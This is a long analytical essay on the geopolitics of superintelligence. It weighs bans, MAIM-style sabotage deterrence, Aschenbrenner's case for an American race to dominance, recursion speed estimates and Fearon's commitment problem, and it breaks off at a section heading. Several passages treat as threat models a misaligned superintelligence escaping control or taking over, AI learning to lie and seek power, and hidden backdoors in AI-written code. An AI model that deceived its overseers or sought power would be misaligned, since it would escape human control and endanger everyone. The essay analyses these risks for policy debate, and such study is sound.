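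### The campaign for a ban in 2026

Writing in Persuasion in June 2026, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international agreement to ban superintelligence. He argued that nuclear weapons are tools under human control, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives. He wrote that no country has an interest in anyone building one, "including itself." He added that even if one scientist solved the problem of control, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead with an unsafe system. On this view, proving that one project's system was aligned would not much weaken the case for a ban.

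Miotti proposes milder enforcement than MIRI. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and work with other countries to prevent it abroad. He suggests export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against countries that refuse, but does not call for airstrikes. He thinks governments must act soon, because better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make development impossible to monitor within a few years. In a September TIME article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, he urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

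Governments have not come close to doing this. When Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published MIRI's proposal in conference proceedings in July, they wrote that the political will for it did not exist. In the autumn, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked a summit in Barbados for a multilateral framework with independent oversight, which would be far weaker than a ban (*UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, The Brussels Times). The agreement that several technology executives signed in September, after Donald Trump brought them together, relied mainly on self-regulation.

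### Why MAIM's authors think states have another motive

Hendrycks and Khoja share the fear of losing control but do not think it is enough to explain how states would behave. Scher and colleagues themselves say that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. A government that dismisses the risk of extinction can still understand the danger of being at a rival's mercy, because governments have worried about that for centuries. MAIM can therefore apply to leaders whom Yudkowsky has not persuaded.

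Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. MIRI's draft includes inspections and enforcement, so this objection applies much less to it than to a simple promise to pause. The two sides still disagree about how states would come to accept such a treaty. MIRI hopes states will accept it once they understand the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to need a more immediate reason, which they think the threat of sabotage could provide.

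The two accounts differ most over a superintelligence that stays under control. If Russia became convinced that an American superintelligence would always obey the US government, it would no longer need to fear that the system would escape and kill everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja would still expect Moscow to see it as an imminent threat to Russia's existence.

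## The case for seeking dominance with a controlled superintelligence

Some people accept much of what Hendrycks and colleagues say about the power of a controlled superintelligence but draw the opposite conclusion. If one state will be able to dominate the rest, they want a democracy to gain that ability first.

### The argument for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI until the company fired him. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reported that he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside the essays. AGI is AI that can match skilled humans at every kind of mental work. The fund gives him a financial interest in people taking AGI seriously.

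In the essay *The free world must prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would quickly create a decisive military lead, because billions of automated scientists could do decades of military research in a few years. A state one to three years ahead might then beat its rivals as easily as the coalition beat Iraq in 1991. During an intelligence recursion, a few months' lead could be enough. He expects the advantage to extend to nuclear weapons. Like Hendrycks, he expects better sensors and missile defences, but he also imagines millions of mouse-sized drones finding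 and sabotaging a country's nuclear forces.

He wants the United States to win because it is a democracy. He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and open societies can correct their mistakes. A dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with machines that always obey. That would remove the risk of a coup or an uprising, which every past dictatorship faced, so the dictatorship might last forever.

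The strongest part of the case is that if China would build superintelligence anyway, American restraint would let Beijing gain dominance and decide how to use it.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a proposal based on a similar view. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They think the case for racing is clearer for superintelligence than for AGI, because a country might benefit from AGI mostly by spreading it through its economy, in which case being first would count for less.

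Dario Amodei had published his own version of this argument a month earlier, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and then share the benefits of the technology. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal.

The American government still talks about winning the AI race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called victory "imperative" for the United States and its allies (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025), and Donald Trump has said "Whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kluth, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, 2026). But policy has not followed Aschenbrenner's forecast that the government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028 and lock down the laboratories. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*,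 a check of his forecasts by the blogger Dubach, finds that looser export controls and commercial deals have moved policy away from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

Amodei's emphasis has changed more. In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which, according to the news agency ANI, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. These proposals need not mean abandoning the 2024 plan, since a coalition with a long lead could slow down and stay ahead, but they are much harder to combine with a close race.

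### Why the bid needs alignment

An uncontrolled superintelligence would be useless to a state seeking dominance and might destroy that state, so the attempt is worth making only if the state can align the system. In *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner calls alignment an unsolved but solvable problem.

Developers align current models partly by training them to produce answers that people rate highly. This method fails when the raters can't judge the work. If an AI wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, nobody could tell whether the code contained a hidden way in for attackers. Aschenbrenner also worries that an AI trained by trial and error to make money could learn to lie and seek power, because these strategies often work.

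Aschenbrenner expects developers to work out alignment as they go. They would first align systems only somewhat smarter than humans, using AI assistants to help people check the systems' work and studying whether honesty learned on easy problems carries over to hard ones. If they could trust those systems, they would use them to do the research needed to align their successors. He admits that the step from human-level to vastly superhuman AI might take less than a year. If alignment failed in that year, the country could have given control of its military to a system whose goals nobody understood.

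A numerical example from Katzke and Futerman shows how alignment affects the decision. Suppose the United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built, and that China would have a 20% chance of building one if the United States held back. Suppose it also considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If its engineers put the chance of losing control at 30%, it would hold back. Better alignment can therefore lead a cautious government to seek dominance when it would otherwise hold back.

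Aschenbrenner also argues that a long American lead is the best protection against losing control of AI as well as against China. A state two years ahead could spend six months of its lead checking its systems, while a state two months ahead would be afraid to stop at all.

### How rivals are supposed to respond

Aschenbrenner expects rivals to give in once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. He would then offer China and others a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology. He wants to make the offer partly to prevent a last attempt to sabotage the American project.

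Aschenbrenner's model is the nuclear bargain, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build bombs. But that bargain mainly restrained countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet Union already had them and helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He is asking China to accept the position of a country without the bomb, a much larger concession than the Soviet Union made.

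The offer is also hard to time. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner predicts a limited period before the leader gains a permanent lead, during which the others will have a strong incentive to disable its computing clusters. If the United States makes its offer early in that period, China may still hope to catch up, steal the system or destroy it, but an offer made after the period ends would come too late to prevent an attack. In *The Project*, he says the United States would have to protect its data centres against sabotage and open attack, so even his plan for a negotiated ending relies on defence until a deal is reached.

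### Hardening, hiding and retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe what that defence might look like, without recommending it. The United States could fortify its AI projects, conceal their progress, and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack. They call the strategy risky but say it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory and is not obviously riskier than a world in which states threaten sabotage without agreeing on red lines.

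Proponents' best argument for seeking dominance is that China might be too afraid of nuclear retaliation to attack an American superintelligence project. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, especially if they doubted that an attack would set the project back very far. The United States could therefore deter an attack without perfect defences, as long as China was unsure of success and feared the response.

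AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes one form of hardening: fortress-like data centres, some of them underground, modelled on the sealed facilities where American agencies handle highly classified material. But Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI warn in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that a project built from existing supplies could have Chinese sabotage devices hidden deep inside its data centres. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

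Hardening could also make an attack more violent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, a frightened rival could stop them only with missiles. Concealing projects could lead a rival to wrongly conclude that a particular data centre was training the most advanced system yet and fire on it.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rivals will not wait for the winner to dictate terms. This is a strong reply to a plan that depends on rivals giving in, because Aschenbrenner himself expects them to have strong reasons to attack first. It is weaker against Wildeford and Delaney's alternative, which is to deter rivals who would like to attack by making them too afraid or too unsure of success. People who favour hardening data centres reject Hendrycks and Khoja's premise that the centres will stay vulnerable.

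### Whether the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman, researchers at Convergence Analysis and the University of Oxford, try to refute the case for racing using its own premises. They accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they conclude that China might reasonably attack an American project before it was finished.

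They see only three ways for the United States to avoid that danger. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The project might stay secret, which they, like Hendrycks, think unlikely. Or China might expect to win the race itself and see no need to attack, but then the race would be too close for the United States to have the safety margin Aschenbrenner wants.

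Wildeford and Delaney's strategy depends on a fourth possibility, that China understands the stakes, sees the project and expects to lose, but is too frightened of retaliation to attack. Katzke and Futerman recognise this possibility, but they think a government in that position might gamble that a limited strike would lead only to a limited war. The case for racing on these terms therefore requires confidence about how Chinese leaders would act under extreme pressure.

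Their numerical example leaves out the danger of war, which can reverse its result. If going ahead also carried a 15% chance (an invented figure) of a war as bad as defeat, the total risk would be 15% plus a tenth of the remaining 85%, or 23.5%. Holding back, with its 20% risk, would then be safer.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that the conditions for dominance make alignment harder. If AI improved gradually, other countries could catch up or intervene in time, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very fast jump in capability. A fast jump also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the new systems. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident of both dominance and control. But Aschenbrenner already accepts that the jump would be dangerous and relies on a long lead to get through it. The argument also doesn't apply to a state that has kept control.

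A table of payoffs to one of two competing states can represent the dispute. Its top row gives Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's model of the case for racing.

| View | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With the supporters' numbers, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it would race even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With the critics' numbers, a state does best by holding back as long as its rival does too, which is a trust dilemma. Taken literally, Katzke and Futerman's figures imply that a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's figures,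 the threshold is one in three, although they intend their numbers to show only the order of preference.

Both calculations depend on how much a state gains by racing alone. The critics think it gains less than it would from mutual restraint, because the winner might lose control, start a war or ruin its own institutions. Aschenbrenner thinks the winner gains a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage, so he calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful. He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by cheating, whereas a state that cheated on an AI treaty might gain a decisive advantage. Proof of alignment would strengthen his argument, since a state certain of keeping control would expect more from winning. The critics would then have to show that the risks of war and domestic harm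 were reason enough to hold back.

### The risks a winner would still face

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from AGI and argue that alignment would remove only one, a world takeover by misaligned AI. People controlling an aligned system could still misuse it. A frightened rival could start a preventive war. A series of disruptions could wear down a society until it collapsed, or people could gradually hand so much power to obedient AIs that they could not take it back.

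A supporter of racing might answer that the winner's AI would help manage all of these problems, and that nobody would start a preventive war against a state that had already become dominant. This is plausible after victory but does little to address the dangers before it. Many of the remedies are also political, such as laws and agreements between governments, and a race leaves less time for them and for alignment research. If a race makes AI develop twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to align them. This is partly true, but researchers would still have less time to study each system.

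An uncomfortable objection for people who want democracy to win is that victory could end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their own country and could carry out a coup. Aschenbrenner shares this fear about company executives, and in *The Project* he proposes putting the government in charge, with its courts, its constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders. But he also warns that dictators would use obedient machines to replace people who might refuse, and an American superintelligence that always obeyed its controllers would remove the same safeguard. Katzke and Futerman want it to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, which requires more than aligning it to obey.

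Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend international cooperation as the alternative to racing. They leave open whether states should adopt MAIM, which could buy time for safety work but could also lead to nuclear escalation. They also suspect that a decisive advantage is harder to obtain than supporters of racing think.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing is strongest if a state's restraint can influence its rival. In 2025 they argued that no real race to AGI was under way, citing modest government investment and a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no good evidence of a Chinese bid. If so, racing could create the competitor it was meant to beat. By 2026 Kluth was describing the United States and China as hurtling forward, with Beijing unwilling to ease off while it was slightly behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its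 rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they think this is never certain. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should plan for a full-scale Chinese effort.

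## Whether control would bring dominance

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks both expect a controlled superintelligence to make dominance possible, though Aschenbrenner wants the United States to achieve it and Hendrycks wants to stop any state from doing so. If they are wrong, the half of MAIM's argument that concerns controlled systems fails. Rivals would still have reason to fear a system that nobody controlled, but one that obeyed its owner would look more like the military advantages that states already live with. Proof of alignment would then do much more to reassure rivals.

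Control leads to dominance only if three things happen. A state's lead in AI has to give it superintelligence that its rivals lack. The superintelligence has to design weapons that the state can build and field before anyone catches up. Those weapons have to protect the state from nuclear retaliation. These steps are separate, since AI research could speed up tenfold while shipyards worked no faster, but people on both sides of the debate tend to treat them as one.

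### Three reasons for doubt

In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney gave three reasons why superintelligence need not bring world domination. AI may improve without any sudden jump, so that no country gets far ahead. China may be able to steal the weights of American models. And nuclear powers can probably harden their forces well enough to retaliate after an AI-enabled first strike.

Gradual progress and theft would keep the capability gap small. The argument about nuclear forces doesn't depend on the size of that gap, so it could hold even if an intelligence recursion left China far behind.

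Delaney, who reviewed the arguments in December 2025, agrees with Khoja that the size of the capability gap matters more than who reaches superintelligence first. But he thinks chips and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude, so a lead that began to grow could become very large. The leader could also use an early advantage to interfere with its rivals' AI projects.

Delaney put the chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered by an American superintelligence at about 70%. By disempowered he meant that the Communist Party would be ousted or China would stop being a great power. The figure is his judgement of what China would expect, not of how likely dominance is, and his reasons for it include a misaligned superintelligence taking over both countries.

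The six-month Chinese lag that Wildeford and Delaney describe is the main evidence that gaps stay small, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not dispute that the two countries were probably only months apart. But the estimate is rough and more than a year old, and it covers 2022 to 2025, when people still did most AI research. It also compares only the quality of models, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on the number of chips available to run them too. Delaney similarly argues that, with fewer chips, China might be unable to compete even if theft gave it the same models.

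### What a four-month lead is worth

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion would break the pattern of the past few years. If the United States started one four months before China could, and it made research ten times faster, the American project would complete about forty months' worth of progress before the Chinese one began, instead of four. If China then ran its own recursion at the same speed, it would still be four months behind, but each of those months would contain ten months of progress at the old pace.

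Hendrycks and colleagues say that "even if" a recursion sped up development only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They offer the tenfold figure as a cautious assumption and do not derive it.

If progress were twice as fast, a four-month lead would yield eight months' worth of progress at the earlier pace. That is only slightly more than the six-month lead the United States held from 2022 to 2025, which did not bring it close to dominance.

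The two cases differ in how much extra computing power the rival would need to keep up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, eight months' worth of progress would let the leader match its rival with about half the computing power, and the rival could make up the difference by using twice as many chips. With forty months' worth, the leader would need only about a thirty-ninth of the computing power, and no rival is likely to have 39 times as many chips.

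Theft would also work less well during a fast recursion. If the leader's research ran at ten times the old speed, a model stolen a month ago would already be ten months of progress out of date, though that is much better than forty. If the thief had fewer chips and its research ran at only five times the old speed, the gap would then widen by five months of progress every month.

### How close AI research is to sustaining itself

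The case for a large gap therefore depends on how much AI can speed up its own development. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems were doing 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Both companies were assessing themselves and have commercial reasons to look advanced.

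Anthropic's figure is also far short of a recursion. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times faster. The rapid rise from 1% is better evidence for Hendrycks and Khoja's view than the level itself.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. The test multiplies three quantities:

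- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- how much research effort a more capable model adds;
- how much capability better algorithms bring.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than one.

They measured capability on an index that Epoch AI, a research institute, compiles from many benchmarks. From past data, they estimated the return to research effort at about 1 and the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to make AI research more than about 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15).

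Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how much each point has raised productivity so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported that using Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true gain would be even lower. But 9% is an average over the period, and they think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

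*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, is more pessimistic and warns that automation could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and senior scientists at OpenAI and Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity.

*“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, 董's Chinese summary of the paper, reports that the paper cites studies putting the return to research effort between about 1.2 and 1.9. It also reports a calculation that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI research became fully automated and similar returns continued. This gives the tenfold figure some support, but those are two large conditions, and the returns come from a period when humans did the research.

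The two papers disagree about the return to research. If it were 1.9 instead of 1, Cunningham and colleagues' threshold would fall from 15% to about 8%, just below their generous estimate of 9%. With inputs this uncertain, nobody can be confident whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

Even if the September paper is right, the speed-up would be gradual. Suppose research speed grows by the same percentage every month and reaches ten times its original pace after 18 months. A rival that started its own recursion four months late would begin about five months of progress behind, measured at the original pace. If it followed the same path, it would be about 31 months of progress behind by the time the leader reached tenfold speed. The gap still becomes very large, but this takes more than a year, which gives the rival much longer to notice and respond than the simple forty-month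 example suggests.

A rival might still misread what it saw. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that AI research can begin to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification. In its model, several organisations that share improvements can set off an acceleration that none could sustain alone. If self-amplification starts that way, a country that sealed off its project to protect its lead might slow itself down.

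The acceleration could also stop early. The September paper accepts that limited computing power, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on it. Cunningham and colleagues show how an early stop might happen with an example in which training a model depends on two procedures that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that procedure's computing needs to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up and then stall, and a leader that had hoped for a tenfold gain would have a twofold one.

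### Building the weapons

A state that gets far ahead and controls its superintelligence would still need weapons. The skills that make AI good at improving AI may not make it equally good at designing weapons.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in areas where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as software and mathematics, and expect slower progress in messier areas. Algorithms for a missile interceptor might come quickly, but engineers would still have to test the interceptor against real targets. A country could therefore be years ahead on AI benchmarks but have a much smaller lead in military technology.

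Production is a further obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that even if superintelligence supplied the plans for a comprehensive missile defence, how fast a country could build it might depend on its existing industry. They also note that Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany used tanks better in the Second. They warn that many countries rely on Chinese manufacturers for key drone and robot parts. An American government seeking dominance over China might therefore need Chinese components to turn its lead in AI into millions of drones.

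To bring dominance, a lead in superintelligence has to last until the weapons it designs are ready. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence designs a missile shield in a week and American factories need three years to build it. China would then have three years to steal the design, add warheads, improve its own AI or attack the factories.

People who expect dominance can reply that a superintelligence would also design better factories and the robots to run them. Delaney describes a path on which the leader builds an economic advantage, then an industrial one and eventually a military one, while hampering its rivals' AI. That path is plausible, but it is slower than a sudden breakthrough and gives rivals more opportunities to interfere.

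Cyberweapons are the main exception, since a state can copy software without building anything. Any early advantage a controlled superintelligence gave its owner would probably be in hacking.

### Escaping nuclear retaliation

Hacking is also the threat that nuclear forces are easiest to protect against. Delaney points out that a state can air-gap its nuclear command systems, meaning physically disconnect them from outside networks. Cyberweapons, which a leader could field fastest, are therefore among the weapons that a careful nuclear power can best defend against. Finding submarines or shooting down missiles would require manufacturing sensors and interceptors.

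Delaney also considers more exotic attacks, such as swarms of tiny drones that set off small explosions to jam missile launchers. He thinks these are unlikely to disable a whole arsenal and could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch in retaliation.

The history of missile defence gives some support to this view. During the Cold War, the United States spent heavily on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to intercept incoming nuclear missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it when explaining why attackers tend to have the advantage over defenders, and they say that an impermeable shield proved unfeasible. They could answer that a superintelligence might succeed where human engineers failed. Still, an AI-designed shield would have to be much better than past efforts.

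Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which would almost certainly let a state achieve its aims against any enemy, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so with almost no harm to itself. If the United States had only a decisive advantage, it might win a war with China but lose several cities. The US government would therefore have good reason to avoid that war, and China would keep some bargaining power.

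The sceptics' case seems strongest at this last step, but it works better as a forecast than as reassurance to the state that feels threatened. An attacker's doubts about its own weapons protect its target, but the target has doubts too. China couldn't check whether a much more advanced rival had found a way to track its submarines, and the rival would try hard to hide any such ability. A state can therefore reasonably fear an attack even when it is safe from one.

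### What would settle the question

The question that evidence could settle soonest is whether a lead in AI can become superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They would also like randomised trials of how much a more capable model raises people's productivity.

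According to InfoCom, the September paper calls for governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and to make the companies report how much of their research is automated. A foreign government would learn from these reports only if it could see them, and the leader might have strong reasons to keep them secret.

Evidence of a weapons advantage would come from how quickly factories turned AI-generated designs into working equipment. It would be much harder to tell whether a rival could still retaliate, because a state can test interceptors against a few missiles but can't rehearse a full nuclear exchange with an enemy who is trying to defeat its defences, so nobody could be sure that nuclear deterrence had failed until somebody acted on that belief.

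Wildeford and Delaney think a government would need to be very confident that superintelligence would bring dominance before it threatened force. Their point is convincing for missile strikes, which could start a nuclear war, but less so for covert sabotage, which carries less risk and which a government might order on a much weaker suspicion.

A government could also make the opposite mistake of doing too little. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. China's leaders could therefore have good intelligence about an American project and still fail to see what it would lead to.

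But a government that took the possibility seriously would have reason to act before it had proof. A recursion is easiest to disrupt early, when its outcome is least clear, and if the leader achieved dominance, its rivals could no longer do anything about it. According to the September paper, the mere prospect of a decisive advantage could cause an international conflict, even though it is uncertain whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

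## Whether proof of alignment would change a rival's decision

Suppose American engineers prove that a superintelligence will always do what the US government wants, and Chinese and Russian experts check the proof and accept it. Nobody can do this today, but imagining it shows how much of the threat of sabotage would remain even with perfect evidence.

Even then, Beijing and Moscow would have little protection from a much stronger American government except its promise to behave well. Political scientists, who have studied such promises mostly to explain wars unrelated to AI, argue that they can fail even when everyone knows they are sincere.

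### Why a sincere promise can fail

The argument comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight, since war destroys things that both sides value. If they agree on who would probably win, they could divide whatever they are disputing roughly as a war would and avoid the destruction. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies his argument to superintelligence, using the example of a strong country with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. Both would be better off if the weak country handed over 80% of the expected spoils instead of fighting.

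Fearon found two convincing reasons why such deals fail. First, governments have private information about their strength and determination, and they gain by exaggerating, so they may disagree about what a fair deal would be. Second, even if they agree about everything, they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal, because no authority above them can enforce it. He called this a commitment problem and traced preventive war to it.

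In an example with invented numbers, two countries dispute something that yields a benefit of 1 every year. Both value next year's benefit at 90% of this year's, so the whole future stream is worth 10. They are evenly matched today. Each would lose 1 by going to war, and the winner would keep the whole stream. Fighting now is therefore worth 4 to each side (half of 10, minus 1), while a permanent even split is worth 5, so both prefer the split.

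From next year, however, one country will have a 90% chance of winning a war. The declining country would then expect to gain nothing from fighting (a tenth of 10, minus 1), so it would have to accept any offer, even nothing. Before then, the rising country can give it at most all of this year's benefit, which is worth 1. Fighting today is worth 4, so the declining country attacks.

Fearon showed that, in general, the declining country attacks when δP2 − P1 is greater than C(1 − δ)², where P1 and P2 are the rising country's chances of winning before and after the shift, C is the cost of war to the declining country, and δ is the weight both countries give to next year. In the example, 0.31 is greater than 0.01, so the declining country attacks. If the rising country's chance of winning rose only from 50% to 55%, δP2 − P1 would be slightly negative and the declining country would not attack.

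Fearon stressed that the two governments in his model understand each other's motives perfectly. Neither is lying or especially greedy. The rising country will ask for more next year because it will be able to get more. The declining country attacks to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it has no fear of invasion. Russia could likewise be certain that America would never invade it and still have a reason to stop an American superintelligence.

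Fearon's historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thought the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. He added that this fear probably did not cause the war by itself and only made German leaders more willing to risk one.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found that several kinds of war Fearon had treated separately share the same mechanism, in which the danger comes from a large and rapid shift in power. An intelligence recursion might produce such a shift.

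Superintelligence could also remove the usual penalties for breaking a promise. A country that breaks a treaty today can expect to lose trade and military partners. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the rest of the world could not meaningfully punish a state that had become dominant. Fearon compared a related problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but might each be tempted to shoot the other in the back. People who expect to deal with each other again usually have a reason to behave, but that reason disappears when one betrayal can eliminate the victim.

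Proof of alignment would not address a rival's fears about a government's future demands, because it shows only that the AI obeys that government. The LessWrong post suggests better lie detection as a possible remedy, since it could show that leaders intend to keep the treaties they sign. On Fearon's account, this would help with hidden motives but not with the commitment problem, which exists even when promises are sincere. A dominant government could also refuse to take the test again.

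A more hopeful view is that the main danger is ignorance. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period before advanced AI arrives, when they cannot judge what their rivals have. If she is right, a proof of alignment would help by removing one large uncertainty.

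But Powell gives a reason to doubt that more information is always reassuring. British leaders in the 1930s were unsure what Hitler wanted, and the more they learned, the surer they became that they would rather fight him than satisfy him. A proof of alignment might have a similar effect on Beijing, because it would settle the worry that the AI would escape control but also confirm that the American system worked.

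### A model of the rival's choice

A simple model, invented for illustration and not taken from any of these authors, keeps the fear of losing control apart from the fear of domination. It describes a government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's project. As before, p is the chance that the rival loses control of its superintelligence. Let U be the harm to the watching government if that happens. Let d be the chance that a superintelligence under control makes its owner dominant, and D the harm of living under that dominance. If the watching government does nothing, its expected loss is

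H = pU + (1 − p)dD.

If the government attempts sabotage, it suffers a loss c from retaliation, including the risk of war, whether or not the attempt works. With probability s the sabotage succeeds and removes the danger. Otherwise the government faces the same expected loss H as before. Its total expected loss is c + (1 − s)H, which is smaller than H when sH is greater than c, so it sabotages in that case.

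If d stays fixed, lowering p lowers H only when U is greater than dD, meaning that a loss of control would harm the rival more than a controlled system would be expected to. A perfect proof would bring p down to zero but leave H at dD, so it would end the threat only if sdD is less than c.

The commitment problem affects D. If the leader could bind itself to treat everyone well, domination would be fairly harmless and D would be small. Because it can't, the rival has to estimate D for a government that is free to change its mind.

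### Three rivals

The three rivals in the table below all set U at 100, the chance of successful sabotage at 0.8 and its cost at 20. Proof of alignment cuts the chance of losing control from 0.30 to 0.01. The remaining 1% is the chance of losing control in ways that a proof about one system cannot rule out, such as somebody deliberately releasing a different AI.

| The rival's beliefs | sH before proof | sH after proof | Does it still threaten sabotage? |
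|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5, D = 30 | 32.4 | 12.7 | No |
| d = 0.8, D = 90 | 64.3 | 57.8 | Yes |
| D = 100, and proof raises d from 0.6 to 0.9 | 57.6 | 72.1 | Yes, with more reason than before |

The first rival thinks dominance is as likely as not and would find it unpleasant but bearable. Before the proof, its expected loss is 30 from losing control plus 10.5 from domination. Multiplying the total of 40.5 by 0.8 gives 32.4, well above the cost of sabotage. After the proof, the total falls to 15.85, and sabotage is no longer worthwhile. Most of this government's fear was about losing control, so the proof removes most of it. A much weaker proof would also end the threat, as long as it brought p below about 0.12.

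The second rival thinks dominance is likely and almost as bad as extinction. The proof slightly lowers the loss it expects from letting the project continue, but at 57.8 that is still nearly three times the loss from carrying out sabotage. Even at p = 0 the expected loss would be 57.6, so no further work on alignment could change this government's decision.

With the third rival, the proof makes things worse, because the leader gains more from an AI it can trust. A government that controls its system but doesn't quite trust it might keep it away from weapons design and military command. Once engineers prove that the system obeys, that hesitation disappears, and the rival raises its estimate of d. An increase from 0.6 to about 0.72 would cancel the whole benefit of the proof, so the estimate doesn't need to reach 0.9.

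### Which beliefs would make proof enough

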